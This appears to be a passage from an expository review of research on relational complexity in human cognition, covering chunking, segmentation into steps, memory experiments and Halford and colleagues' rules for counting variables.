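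If every vector has 10 units, a binary relation needs 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 binding units, because the name of the relation has a vector too. Each further argument multiplies the number by ten:

| Relation | Vectors | Binding units |
|---|---|---|
| Unary | 2 | 100 |
| Binary | 3 | 1,000 |
| Ternary | 4 | 10,000 |
| Quaternary | 5 | 100,000 |

The same 1,000 units can store more facts. To store "Tom loves Wendy", the network adds its products to those already there. To find out whom John loves, you multiply each binding unit's activation by the matching activations for "loves" and "John" and add up the results, which gives Mary's vector. The answer is exact if the stored vectors are at right angles to one another and have length 1. The network can find any other missing member in the same way.

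Halford and colleagues suggest that this steep rise in the number of units may explain why people can't relate many variables, but one of their own simulations complicates that explanation. They built a network for quaternary relations with 16 units per vector, which has 16⁵ = 1,048,576 binding units, and removed 93.75 per cent of them. The remaining 65,536 are as many as a complete network for ternary relations would have, yet the network could still reliably tell stored facts from others. They take this as a sign that the limit is soft. They also found that a network tolerates more damage when it stores fewer facts for its size, so a quaternary relation with few facts may need far fewer than 100,000 units.

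#### Combining two vectors into one

Chunking reduces the number of vectors. Halford and colleagues list four ways to turn the vectors for *b* and *c* into one.

Concatenation puts the two vectors end to end, so the chunk has 20 units. The ternary relation then needs 10 × 10 × 20 = 2,000 binding units instead of 10,000.

Superposition adds the vectors unit by unit. The chunk has 10 units and the relation needs 1,000 binding units.

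Circular convolution multiplies every unit of *b* by every unit of *c* and adds the 100 products in ten groups of ten, so the chunk again has 10 units and the relation needs 1,000 binding units.

The fourth way uses a learned function to assign a single vector to each combination of *b* and *c*, so the chunk is a label.

A small example shows how much the first three preserve. Suppose *b* and *c* can each be 0 or 1, and the network represents 0 by the vector (1, 0) and 1 by the vector (0, 1):

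| *b*, *c* | Concatenation | Superposition | Circular convolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 0, 1 | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 1, 0 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 1, 1 | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 2) | (1, 0) |

Concatenation gives a different chunk for each pair. With these vectors, superposition and convolution produce only summary values. Superposition records how many ones there are but not which variable has them, and convolution records only whether *b* and *c* are equal, which is their parity. Other vectors can preserve more, but when *b* and *c* draw on the same vectors, neither method records their order, because swapping them gives the same result.

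Concatenation preserves both vectors, but the network still loses the three-way relation, because half of its 2,000 binding units connect *a* with *b* and the other half connect *a* with *c*. In the four sports facts, the place is *a*, the person is *b* and the game is *c*. To find where John played soccer, the network adds the places that go with John (the school once and the park once) to the places that go with soccer (the park twice and the school once). The park gets 3 and the school gets 2. The scores are the same for Mark. But Mark did play soccer at the school and John did not, so no cut-off can give the right answer for both. The features of *b* and *c* do influence the answer, as Halford and colleagues say, but only through their separate pairings with *a*.

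Labels can preserve the three-way relation, but they may not save any units. If each of the 100 pairs of *b* and *c* has its own label, and the labels must not interfere with one another, their vectors must all be at right angles. That takes 100 units, so the relation needs 10 × 10 × 100 = 10,000 binding units, as many as without chunking. Labels of 10 units can represent only ten pairs without interference. Labels therefore save units when people use only a small fraction of the possible combinations, or when they can accept some confusion between similar ones. English, for example, has 676 possible pairs of letters, but only a few dozen are common words.

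Halford and colleagues are less sure about convolution when a model uses it for both binding and chunking. In Plate's model, circular convolution already binds the variables, and they don't see how it could compress them further. They also object that Plate's vectors are random, so a chunk doesn't resemble its parts and the features of *b* and *c* could not influence *a*. This second objection is hard to reconcile with their own inclusion of convolution among the ways to form a chunk.

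#### Unchunking

To unchunk, the network splits the chunk's vector into separate vectors for *b* and *c* and connects them with the other vectors as a full ternary relation. How easy this is depends on how the chunk was formed, since a concatenated vector contains both parts but a label requires the network to look them up. In the small example above, the vector (1, 1) could have come from either of two pairs, so it doesn't determine which pair to restore.

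Halford and colleagues use unchunking in a model of analogy called STAR. In one problem, the model compares "John shouted at Tom, which caused Tom to hit John" with "Mary shouted at Wendy, which caused Wendy to hit Mary". It first chunks each event, so that each story becomes "one event caused another", and matches the two stories at that level. At this point it cannot access the fact that the person who was shouted at did the hitting. It then opens the two shouting events and matches John with Mary and Tom with Wendy. Finally, it opens the two hitting events and checks that the same matches hold. If the second story ended with Mary hitting Wendy, the stories would still match while the events were chunks, and the difference would appear only when the model opened them.

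They also suggest that children's concepts develop in a similar way. Young children may represent some things as wholes, and only later separate them into variables that they can relate to each other.

### Whether chunks make room in memory

If a chunk takes up one place in working memory instead of several, it should leave more room for other material. Thalmann and colleagues tested this by measuring memory for material outside the chunk. They had 20 students learn two lists of two words and two lists of four words until they could recall them perfectly. On each trial after that, the students saw two lists and then typed both from memory. Each list was either one they had learned or a new combination of other words.

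The students remembered a new list better when the other list was one they had learned. The length of the learned list (the chunk) made no difference when they recalled the new list first. For new lists of two and four words, the data were about 42 and 16 times more likely if chunk length had no effect than if it had one.

But no word appeared in more than one of these chunks, so the students could recognise a learned list from its first word and remember only that word. In the next experiments, Thalmann and colleagues used chunks that shared elements, such as familiar three-letter acronyms. A person who sees F and then B can't yet know whether the next letter will be I. Chunks still helped, but larger ones now took up more working memory than smaller ones. A chunk also improved memory for other material only when it came early in the sequence, not at the end.

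Thalmann and colleagues explain this by the order of events. People have to hold the separate letters before they can replace them with a chunk. By then the letters have already interfered with memory for earlier items, so the chunk can make room only for later ones. Something similar may apply to relations. A person working out a velocity has to hold the distance and the time together first, so chunking them into a velocity would reduce the load only in later steps.

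Norris and colleagues doubt that all chunks free up space in short-term memory. They describe another way familiar groups could help, called redintegration, in which people hold the separate words in short-term memory as usual and use their knowledge of familiar groups to reconstruct words they have partly forgotten. For example, people who half-remember the word "lisp" tend to recall it as "list", which is more common. Redintegration would improve memory for the familiar groups but would not affect memory for anything else.

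They tested this with lists of seven words that contained up to three learned pairs, mixed with single words. After each list, 28 people chose which of two words had been in it. They recognised about 80 per cent of the words in pairs and 73 per cent of the single words, and both figures stayed the same however many pairs the list contained. A second experiment with more training gave the same pattern. In a third, people recalled the lists in order, and they remembered single words better when there were more pairs. But most of that gain came from one position in the lists with three pairs, where the single word could appear in only a few positions.

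With chunks of three words, Norris and colleagues found a pattern that did suggest chunking freed space in working memory. They conclude that recoding has a drawback, which outweighs the benefit for pairs. They also suggest that testing each list separately, as the other study did, may have encouraged people to treat the lists as units. The disagreement matters for conceptual chunking because the simplest chunks, such as [*bc*], have only two parts. If variables behave like words, which nobody has shown, people may gain little from chunking two of them unless they use the chunk many times.

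### Access to what a chunk contains

Two studies reach different conclusions about whether people who use a chunk still have its contents in mind. Huang and Awh (2018) argue in *Chunking in working memory via content-free labels* that people have only a label in mind, which points to the contents in long-term memory. They compare this to business partners who discuss "Plan A" and "Plan B" and look up the details in a document when they need them. On this account, retrieving a chunk's contents should take time.

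In their first experiment, 32 people saw eight colours for 400 milliseconds, arranged in four pairs. A second later they had to say which of two colours had been in a certain position. In some blocks of trials the colours always came in the same pairs, and in others the arrangement was random. A second experiment used letters, which either formed the words GO, HI, BY and ME or were mixed up. Huang and Awh estimated from the number of correct answers how many of the eight items people remembered:

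| | Items remembered, familiar pairs | Items remembered, random | Response time, familiar pairs | Response time, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 4.79 | 3.48 | 1,291 ms | 1,108 ms |
| Letters | 5.95 | 4.04 | 1,474 ms | 1,300 ms |

People remembered more with familiar pairs but took about 180 milliseconds longer to answer. They answered faster about the top colour of a familiar pair than the bottom one, and about the first letter of a word than the second. These differences were much smaller in the random arrangements, which suggests that people went through a chunk's contents in a fixed order.

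Two further experiments, with 40 people each, limited the time to answer. With 2.5 seconds, people remembered 4.10 colours from familiar pairs and 2.76 from random ones. With one second, they remembered 2.41 and 2.28. For letters, the scores were 5.16 and 3.43 with more time, and 2.37 and 2.14 with only 875 milliseconds. The smaller advantage under the shorter limits is good evidence that some of the contents take time to retrieve. But if people had held only labels, you might expect them to do worse with familiar pairs than with random ones when they had no time to retrieve the contents, and they did not. Perhaps they had time to retrieve some of the contents, or still had some in mind.

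Allen, DeStefano and Brady (2021), in *Chunks are not "Content-Free"*, argue for the second possibility. Their test uses details that vary from trial to trial, so long-term memory can't supply them. Someone who sees a white circle with a yellow one inside might remember it as an egg. If they have only that label, they will know the middle was yellow but not which shade.

In one experiment, 75 people saw three coloured objects at a time, such as a backpack and a stapler. Each object appeared in its usual colour 80 per cent of the time, but its brightness varied unpredictably. Most questions were about the object and its colour, and a quarter were about its brightness. People got better at both over the experiment. In the second half, when an object had its usual colour and people had picked the right object, they also picked the right brightness 72.3 per cent of the time, compared with the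 50 per cent expected from guessing.

In the other experiment, another 75 people saw four pairs of letters, with each letter in bold or italics. On half of the trials the pairs were words such as WE and TO. As expected, people remembered the letters better when they formed words. They also remembered the type style better, although the words gave no clue to it. Allen and colleagues also measured how closely memory for the style depended on memory for the letter, and got almost the same score for words (23.5 per cent) as for random pairs (22.7 per cent).

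Allen and colleagues found no difference in response times in either experiment, and suggest that the earlier delays could have come from other factors, such as the strength of the memory or the complexity of the question. Those factors could account for the slower answers, but they don't obviously explain why a time limit removed the advantage of familiar pairs. Allen and colleagues also say that people may have kept the details only because they knew there would be questions about them. They conclude only that chunks can contain content.

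Both results could be right if people can choose what to keep along with a label. Allen and colleagues compare their view to Gobet and Simon's theory of chess expertise, in which players remember positions using templates. A template has a fixed core of pieces, plus slots that the player fills differently for each game. In terms of relations, a template is a partial chunk, in which the constant parts become one unit and some of the variables stay open.

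### Memory for items and the use of relations

Almost all of these experiments test memory for items, such as which word was in the list, which colour was at the top, or which letter was bold. The second principle of chunking concerns whether a person can use the relations among the parts while they are chunked. Someone might remember every part and still have to unpack the chunk before relating one part to another. The link between letter and type style is the closest any of these experiments comes to a relation inside a chunk, but people only had to remember that link.

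A direct test would be to teach people a relation among three variables, *a*, *b* and *c*, let them practise until *b* and *c* worked as one, and then compare how well they could find *a* from the chunk with how well they could find *b* from *a* and *c*. If the principle is right, they would have to unpack the chunk to find *b*, which would take time and mental effort. None of the four memory studies ran this test.

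Halford and colleagues discuss one experiment in which chunking could have affected the use of a relation. In 1995 Goswami showed three- and four-year-olds glasses of lemonade that were a quarter full, half full and full, and asked them to find the matching box of chocolates. A child who understands the order of all three amounts will get every answer right. But a child could also chunk "half" and "full" together as "larger" and treat the quarter as "smaller". This chunk fails the condition for a lossless summary, because half and full have the same value but go with different boxes. The child would always be right about the quarter but have to guess between two boxes for the others, which gives 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2, or 67 per cent correct.

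When the boxes were in different positions from the glasses, the three-year-olds were right 54 per cent of the time and the four-year-olds 87 per cent. Halford and colleagues conclude that the three-year-olds gave no sign of using a ternary relation. They point out that nobody tested whether the four-year-olds' 87 per cent was reliably above 67, and that these children were on average only a month short of five. Halford and colleagues calculated the 67 per cent from a strategy that children could have used, but Goswami's scores do not show whether any child used it.

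## Segmentation into steps done one after another

In segmentation, a person keeps the variables separate and deals with a few at a time, rather than treating several as one, as in chunking. They choose an order for the steps so that each step relates no more variables than they can manage. They keep the result of each step and use it in a later one, until they reach the answer. These results are called intermediate variables, and they appear in neither the question nor the answer, like the carried 1 when someone adds 79 and 86 in their head.

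Halford and colleagues give counting, putting things in order and multi-digit arithmetic as examples of segmentation. People can't tell at a glance exactly how many objects are in a large set, so they count them one or a few at a time.

### Proportion and the weekday problem

Whether 4/8 equals 12/24 depends on all four numbers, so Halford and colleagues classify proportion as a quaternary relation. A person can still check it without relating all four at once, by dividing 4 by 8, remembering 0.5, dividing 12 by 24 and comparing the two results. Each division relates three numbers and the comparison relates two. The person can also cross-multiply and compare 4 × 24 with 8 × 12, which are both 96. The intermediate variables are then products instead of ratios.

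Pascual-Leone thought the two ratios should also count as variables, which would make six. In their reply to the commentators, Halford and colleagues said that the ratios count only if the person computes them, and that computing them replaces one quaternary relation with two ternary ones. They added that to plan this procedure, or to understand why it is valid, a person has to represent the proportion itself, with all four variables. So a child who can divide may still find proportion hard.

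Halford and colleagues make the same point with a problem that the educational psychologist John Sweller analysed in 1993. It asks what day of the week tomorrow is if "five days after the day before yesterday is Friday". They call the problem frustratingly difficult, although most of us know the days of the week very well.

The same problem can be written as an equation. Number the days so that Sunday is 1 and Friday is 6, and let *x* be tomorrow. Today is *x* − 1, the day before yesterday is two days earlier, and five days after that is Friday:

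*x* + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6

This is easy to solve in steps. First 5 − 2 = 3, then 3 − 1 = 2, which leaves *x* + 2 = 6. Subtracting 2 from both sides gives *x* = 4, so tomorrow is Wednesday. Each step relates at most three numbers, and anyone who has learned this kind of algebra knows the order of the steps.

The version in words also has easy steps if you know where to start. Five days before Friday is Sunday, so the day before yesterday was Sunday, today is Tuesday and tomorrow is Wednesday. But the sentence starts with five days after an unknown day, and the only definite day comes last. A reader who takes the words in order can't calculate anything until they reach Friday, and then has to realize that they must count backwards.

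Sweller commented that a word problem and an equation with the same structure must have the same relational complexity. Halford and colleagues disagree, because people solve the two differently. They attribute the load of the word problem to planning, since a person has to represent the structure of the whole task before dividing it into steps. Translating the word problem into the equation doesn't avoid this load, because the person has to see how the two structures correspond.

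This explanation is plausible, but it includes no count of the variables the planner has to relate and cites no experiment that measured the load. People have also had far more practice with equations than with sentences like this one, and practice alone might explain much of the difference. A better test would be to tell people to start from Friday and work backwards, and see how much of the difficulty goes away.

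### Who plans the steps

People work out some procedures for themselves. Children generally have to be taught to add multi-digit numbers, but they develop their own ways of counting, guided by some understanding of its principles. Halford and colleagues conclude that people can devise a series of steps only if they can represent the relations in the task. If the relations exceed their capacity, someone else has to give them the steps, and people get such help with only a small share of their tasks.

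People have invented many procedures for relations of more than four variables. If this requirement were strict, nobody could have invented or taught them. Halford and colleagues' own account allows for such procedures, since it says that someone who knows a subject well can represent its structure as a hierarchy and process one level at a time. A student can plan the seven-variable calculation of force in this way, starting with mass times acceleration and working down. The student represents the whole structure, but in chunks. So the requirement is weaker than it first seems, though a person without suitable chunks still needs help. Trial and error, or notes on paper, might also lead someone to a procedure they could not have planned.

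People who can neither chunk a relation nor find steps for it can still use a simpler representation. Halford and colleagues compare this to running an experiment with three factors and analysing them two at a time, which would find most of the effects but miss any three-way interaction. Someone choosing a restaurant could think about money and then about the importance of the occasion. They would usually choose sensibly but would miss how the two interact.

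Using a simpler representation of a relation is easy to confuse with segmentation, because in both cases the person takes a few variables at a time. In segmentation, later steps use the results of earlier ones, so all the variables can jointly affect the answer. With the simpler representation, the partial results are never combined, and how well the person does depends on the relation. Halford and colleagues expect the person to be right in most respects, but on parity the person would do no better than guessing, because no smaller set of bits gives any information about the parity of the whole set.

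### Sentences and premises that resist steps

In many tasks people can process information in the order it arrives. "The man saw the girl who met the boy who slept" contains three statements, and a reader can work out whom the man saw before reading about the boy. The centre-embedded version, "The boy the girl the man saw met slept", contains the same three statements but puts all three nouns before the first verb, so the reader can't work out who did what until the verbs arrive.

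Halford and colleagues give two reasons why this is so hard in English. Most English speakers have no strategy for taking embedded clauses one by one, and the sentence has few clues about who did what. It has no case markers, which in some languages show whether a noun is the subject or the object, and the word meanings don't help, since boys, girls and men can all see and meet one another. Meaning does help in "The cheese the mouse the cat chased ate was stale", because cats chase mice and mice eat cheese.

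But the sentence about the boy can be split into steps. The last noun and the first verb give "the man saw". The noun just before "the man" is the object, so the man saw the girl. Crossing out "the man saw" leaves "The boy the girl met slept". The same rule now gives "the girl met the boy", and then only "The boy slept" remains. With this rule and a pencil, a reader never has to consider more than two nouns and a verb at once. So the meaning of the sentence is a reducible relation. The sentence is difficult because of its word order and because readers lack a practised rule for undoing that order.

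Halford and colleagues assume that people split sentences into parts and process the parts one after another as far as they can. Centre-embedded sentences make this difficult, so researchers use them to reveal the limit of working memory. Halford and colleagues do not think such sentences are typical.

Premises can also be unclear until someone combines them. Suppose John is smarter than Stan, and Tom is smarter than John. The first premise means John is either first or second of the three, and the second means he is second or third. Together they show that John is second, so Tom is first and Stan is third. Halford and colleagues conclude that segmentation is limited here because neither premise can be fully interpreted alone.

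They also say that this limit applies when people hear the premises once and have to put them together in their heads. If the premises come one at a time and people can move objects around as they go, the problem becomes a series of simple placements.

### Building towers and predicting them

Andrews and Halford compared these two conditions with young children, using coloured blocks and rules such as "red above green" and "green above blue". In the building condition, the children made a tower and could use one rule at a time, putting green on blue and then red on green. In the prediction condition, they had to say in advance whether red or blue would be higher, which meant combining the two rules.

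Building was easier than predicting. This seems to be mainly because the children had to consider fewer relations in a single decision, not because building is concrete and hands-on. Andrews and Halford varied the number of relations while keeping the format the same, and this number accounted for most of the variation in scores. Once they had allowed for it, they found no significant difference between building and predicting. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of the two conditions alone, though it does not show that the format made no difference.

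*What Do Transitive Inference and Class Inclusion Have in Common?* (Phillips, Wilson and Halford, 2009) describes a version with five blocks. The children saw the pairs AB, BC, CD and DE as small towers. For the easy task, they got one pair, such as BC, and then D, A and E, each of which belonged next to a block already in the tower. For the hard task, transitive inference, they had to say whether B or D would be higher in the full tower. A question about A or E would not have tested inference, since each appears in only one pair and a child could learn that A is always on top. Younger and older children both managed the easy task, but only 11 per cent of the three- and four-year-olds succeeded on the hard one, compared with 71 per cent of the six-year-olds.

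In another version, Andrews and Halford asked children to work out the positions of B and D and then to add C. A child who has the whole order in mind can easily see that C goes between them. Among children who had placed B and D correctly, the share who also placed C correctly rose from 42 per cent at age four to 95 per cent at age six. This suggests that the younger children sometimes got B and D right without combining the premises.

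In the building task, the experimenter did the planning. Phillips and colleagues point out that the experimenter handed over the blocks in an order that let each one fit next to a block already in place. If the rules had been that A is above C and A is above B, a child could not have finished the tower without rearranging it or waiting for a third rule. The tower also keeps the result of every earlier step, and once it is complete the child can look to see whether red is above blue. So success at building shows that a child can follow each rule, but not that they could have worked out the order themselves.

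### Dropping the middle term

Phillips and colleagues use category theory, which describes structures by the maps between them, to describe what happens when people segment an inference. In category theory, a product combines two objects into a third, from which two maps recover the originals. For example, the set of all pairs of a colour and a shape is a product, since each pair determines one colour and one shape. Joining two premises in transitive inference gives a product with a constraint, because the premises must share a middle item, as BC and CD share C.

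Building a tower needs no product. A single premise is enough to show where the next block goes.

Now suppose there is a sixth block, F, and an additional pair EF, and the question is whether B is above E. The answer depends on three premises, BC, CD and DE. If a person combines them all at once, they have to consider (B, C, D, E), a relation of four variables. Phillips and colleagues show that the same answer can be reached in two smaller steps:

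| Step | Premises combined | Result | What to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BC and CD | (B, C, D) | BD |
| 2 | BD and DE | (B, D, E) | BE |

After the first step, the person drops C, so the second step involves three variables again. If the person didn't drop a variable between steps, the relation would get larger with each premise.

Dropping C is safe because the question is only whether B is above E, and the answer would be the same whichever block was between B and D. For this question, BD is a lossless summary of the first two premises, in the sense used for chunks. If the question were how many blocks stand between B and E, the person would also have to keep a count.

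The two routes are mathematically equivalent, since a product of three objects is equivalent to a product of two combined with the third. This equivalence isn't evidence that people take the shorter steps. Phillips and colleagues propose the six-block task as a future experiment, and the data they cite come from the simpler task.

### Steps always exist if intermediate variables are allowed

In principle, there is a series of small steps for every relation with a finite number of values. The parity of ten bits shows how much intermediate variables can help. If you count the answer (odd or even), parity relates eleven variables, and it cannot be rebuilt from relations among fewer of them. But a person can go through the row from left to right and keep a running result, which is 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 if it is even:

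| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running result | – | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first step combines two bits and each later step adds one more, so ten bits take nine steps. Each step is a ternary relation among the old result, the next bit and the new result. The last result is 0, so the number of ones is even.

A coin makes the task even easier. The person starts with heads up and turns the coin over at each 1, so heads at the end means the number of 1s is even. They only have to relate each bit to an action (turn the coin or leave it), which is a binary relation. The coin keeps the running result, as the tower does for the children.

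The same can be done for any function of *n* bits, meaning any rule that gives a yes or no for each row. Set the last bit aside. The rule then becomes two rules for the remaining bits, one for rows that end in 1 and one for rows that end in 0. Once you have the answers to both, it takes three steps to choose between them:

1. Check whether the last bit is 1 and the first rule says yes.
2. Check whether the last bit is 0 and the second rule says yes.
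3. Answer yes if either of these is true.

Each of these steps has two inputs. You can split the two shorter rules in the same way until every rule concerns only two bits and so takes one step. A rule on n bits then needs at most 2ⁿ − 3 steps, which is 5 for three bits, 1,021 for ten and about a billion for thirty. The method also covers variables with more than two values, since you can write each value as several bits.

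A procedure with a billion steps is impractical, but most functions have no procedure that is much shorter. Claude Shannon showed this for electrical switching circuits in 1949 with a counting argument. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible rows of ten bits, and a function can output yes or no for each, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ functions. If there are far fewer short procedures than functions, most functions must need long ones.

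Each step of a 95-step procedure combines two bits, each of which is either one of the ten inputs or the result of another step. That makes 105 bits to choose from, or 5,460 pairs. There are ten ways to combine two bits so that both matter, which gives 54,600 options per step and 54,600⁹⁵, or about 2¹⁴⁹⁵, for all 95 steps. Renumbering the steps doesn't change the procedure, so this total includes each procedure 95! times, or about 2⁴⁹² times. Any of the 95 steps could supply the final answer, so dividing by 95! and multiplying by 95 gives about 2¹⁰¹⁰ procedures. Therefore, fewer than one function in a thousand can be computed in 95 steps.

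In general, most functions of *n* bits need about 2ⁿ/*n* steps with two inputs each:

| Number of bits | Parity | Most functions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | About 100 |
| 30 | 29 | About 36 million |

At one step per second, 36 million steps would take more than a year without a break. Halford and colleagues' limit of four variables allows three inputs and a result in each step, but this only roughly halves the number of steps. The same arithmetic applies to circuit tracing, in which researchers follow a neural network's computation step by step.

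We can learn little from these figures, or from the count of irreducible relations, about the functions people actually use, which are usually much more regular. Parity needs so few steps because a single bit can hold everything that matters about the bits so far. Adding long numbers is similar, since only the carried digit passes from one column to the next. A relation is easy to segment when its early steps leave little to remember, even if it can't be split into smaller relations among its original variables.

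### Experiments that supplied the steps

If planning is the hard part, people should do much better when someone else has already divided up the problem. Duncan, Chylinski and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Complexity and compositionality in fluid intelligence* with matrix problems, which are common in tests of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned knowledge). A simple matrix problem has four cells, with the fourth left empty. The person has to work out how the shape in the first cell changes into the shape in the second, then apply the same change to the shape in the third to get the missing one.

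Each shape had three features that could change, and people drew the answer instead of choosing from a list. They could therefore draw one feature at a time, without having to hold the parts in mind or put them together. The combined layout showed all three features in a single matrix, while the separated layout showed each in its own matrix.

Adults with low fluid intelligence did badly with the combined layout, even though it required little memory, and made hardly any of these errors with the separated one. *Cognitive segmentation and fluid intelligence* (2017) also reports that scores on the modified test correlated strongly with those on the Cattell Culture Fair, a standard test of fluid intelligence. Duncan and his co-authors conclude that the critical ability in fluid intelligence is splitting a complex whole into simple parts that a person can attend to separately.

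O'Brien, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive segmentation and fluid reasoning in childhood*, repeated the experiment with 115 children aged six to ten at four Irish primary schools. Each child did ten problems in each layout, with no time limit. With three features per problem, there were 30 to get right in each layout:

| | Combined | Separated |
|---|---|---|
| Share of features correct | 0.56 | 0.89 |
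| Seconds before starting to draw | 11.5 | 6.8 |
| Features drawn in the wrong one of the versions shown | 7.8 | 1.7 |

The children therefore got about 17 features right in the combined layout and 27 in the separated one. Their most common mistake was to draw a version of the feature that appeared in the matrix but was not the answer.

Unlike adults with low fluid intelligence scores, children with low scores did not gain more from the separated layout than those with high scores. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that nearly all children at this age, like the adults with low scores, don't split up the problem unless someone does it for them. Younger children did not benefit more than older ones either.

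The children also did no better with the combined layout if they had done the separated one first. This bears on the idea that people can use steps that someone else has given them. Before the combined test, the experimenter worked through two practice problems with each child, one feature at a time, and told them to do the rest the same way. This instruction helped much less than a page that already separated the features. O'Brien and colleagues can't rule out that the two layouts also differed in their demands on working memory or speed.

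The features in these problems do not interact, so a child who takes them one at a time loses nothing and has no results to combine. The experiments are therefore a good test of whether people find the parts of a problem, but they can't show how well people segment a relation whose variables depend on one another. *A core cognitive operation in problem solving and intelligence* (2021), a later paper from the same unit, describes the divided problems as "trivially easy", but that description would not carry over to a proportion or to John, Stan and Tom.

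Sweller has studied tasks in which the parts do interact. He uses the term element interactivity for the number of interacting elements that a learner must process together, and in his commentary on the 1998 article he confirmed that this number is a good measure of how demanding a task is. Pollock, Chandler and Sweller (2002), in *Assimilating complex information*, taught industrial trainees an electrical testing procedure in two stages. The trainees first learned the separate elements without the connections between them, and then studied the full material. Beginners understood the procedure better this way than when they studied the full material both times, but trainees who already knew more about the subject did not benefit. The learners did not yet understand the procedure after the first stage, but that stage presumably helped because they already knew some of the elements when they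 had to relate them. This is closer to chunking than to segmentation.

People who work from a list of steps have to remember it and apply the right step at the right time. *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* (Duncan, Schramm and colleagues, 2012) describes how people given complex rules may fail to follow some of them, although they can often still recite them. These failures depend on the total complexity of the instructions, even if the person needs only part of them at any moment. *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* (Tschentscher, Mitchell and Duncan, 2017) reports a similar result for a task in which people had to spot targets using one of several independent rules at a time. Adding rules made people with lower fluid intelligence do worse, although they never had to use two together. So a procedure of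 many easy steps can still be too much for someone, particularly if they have only just learned it.

### Questions the steps do not answer

Someone can follow a procedure correctly without being able to answer other questions about the same relation. A child who has learned to check 4/8 = 12/24 by doing two divisions gets 0.5 both times. If the 4 is changed to a 6 and the child is asked what the 24 must become to keep the two sides equal, the child has to divide 6 by 8 to get 0.75, and then divide 12 by 0.75 to get 16. These steps are no harder than the original ones, but the child can't work them out from the original procedure alone. Someone who represents all four variables can work out a procedure for whichever number is missing.

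The same happens when several variables change together. If the 4 doubles and the 24 halves, the fractions become 8/8 and 12/12, which are still equal. The child can check this by dividing again. But to see that it works for every proportion, they have to notice that doubling the 4 doubles the ratio on the left and halving the 24 doubles the ratio on the right. Repeating the divisions tests one set of numbers at a time. If each of the four numbers can take ten values, there are 10,000 sets, and the child would still have to spot the pattern in the results.

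Segmentation loses less than chunking in one respect. A person can't recover the parts from a summary value, but someone working through steps usually still has the original numbers in front of them and can start again. However, they lack a way to use those numbers to answer a different question.

Running a procedure backwards can also take far more work than running it forwards. Anyone who has learned long multiplication can work out 89 × 97 = 8,633 in a few steps, but that procedure doesn't help them find which two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to give 8,633. One way is to divide by each prime in turn, starting with 2, until one divides evenly. The first that does is 89, the twenty-fourth prime. Most adults don't need to search for the factors of 56, because they know 7 × 8 = 56 as a single fact and can start from any of the three numbers.

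## Tests in which neither workaround is available

The limit of about four variables is hard to test because people can get past it by chunking or by working in steps. Pascual-Leone objected that the theory of Halford and colleagues had no explicit rules for when people could do either, which made both "loopholes for explaining away empirical anomalies".

One of his examples was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player has to move the stack from peg A to peg C, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With three discs, disc 3 can't go to C until disc 2 is on B, and disc 2 can't go to B until disc 1 is on C. Halford and colleagues count six variables in this plan, a disc and a peg for each of the three moves. With four discs they count eight, and Pascual-Leone, who thought they had missed a move, counted ten,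 but people still solve these puzzles.

Halford and colleagues explain this by chunking. The player treats discs 1 and 2 as one small pyramid and plans only two moves, the pyramid to B and disc 3 to C, which involves four variables. The player then unpacks the chunk and plans how to move the pyramid, which also involves four. The researchers add that this fits the recorded reasoning of people solving the puzzle. Without such records, there would be no evidence for the chunk apart from the theory itself.

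Pascual-Leone also proposed giving people of different ages sets of problems that are solved in the same way, with each set requiring one more variable than the last. If people can relate at most four variables, and reach that level at about eleven, their scores should stop improving after that age. He reported that they repeatedly kept improving. Halford and colleagues replied that his own theory implies that people can process seven variables in parallel from the age of fifteen, and that he offered no evidence for this. But they did not explain why the scores kept rising. Older teenagers may be better at chunking, but Pascual-Leone was objecting to that kind of explanation.

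### Rules for counting variables

In *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective*, Halford and colleagues replied that their theory did have rules. Researchers have since called this way of counting variables the Method for Analysis of Relational Complexity. The thesis *The Measurement of Task Complexity and Cognitive Ability*, for example, applies it to puzzles in which the solver has to work out who is a knight (always tells the truth) and who is a knave (always lies).

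The main rules in the 1998 article and the reply are:

1. Work out how people do the task, and check this account independently.
2. Count the variables that interact in the hardest step.
3. Count only what varies.
4. Treat several variables as a chunk only if people have had a chance to learn it and the step doesn't use the relations inside it.
5. Treat variables as belonging to separate steps only if people can interpret each step without the others.
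6. Change the number of interacting variables while keeping the rest of the task the same, and stop people working in steps where necessary.

Halford and colleagues illustrate the third rule with two sets of equations. In the first set, *x* + 4 = 7, *x* + 3 = 7, *x* + 4 = 8 and *x* + 3 = 8, both numbers and *x* vary, so the complexity is three. In the second set, *x* + 1 = 7, *x* + 1 = 8, *x* + 1 = 5 and *x* + 1 = 6, the 1 never changes, so the complexity is two, although every equation in both sets has five symbols. They think the second set is probably easier, but they give no data. The rule also means that researchers can't determine the complexity of a relation from a single instance. When Pascual-Leone said that Halford and colleagues had given "John played cricket at the Oval on Sunday" a complexity of four, they answered that its complexity was indeterminate.

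The fourth rule forbids only some chunks. Suppose a child has to decide whether a bowl contains more apples or more fruit. The child can chunk the bananas and pears as "fruit that isn't apples", because the question doesn't depend on how bananas relate to pears. But chunking the apples with the other fruit would hide the relation the question is about. Halford and colleagues therefore count the task as a ternary relation between the apples, the other fruit and all the fruit.

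These rules answer part of the objection. A researcher can no longer say that people chunked two variables if the task required the relation between them. But the first rule, to find out how people do the task, leaves the most room for disagreement, and the choice of facts can change the count as well. Halford and colleagues' own example of an irreducible relation illustrates this. Young children find it hard to understand that a white object looks blue through a blue filter. The relation joins the viewing condition, the object's real colour and the colour a person sees. The article lists two facts:

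- Without the filter, a white object looks white.
- With the filter, a white object looks blue.

In these two facts, the viewing condition alone determines the colour seen, so the relation can be split into binary relations without loss. Adding a blue object, which looks blue with or without the filter, makes the relation irreducible. Halford and colleagues probably had such cases in mind, but their list doesn't include one.

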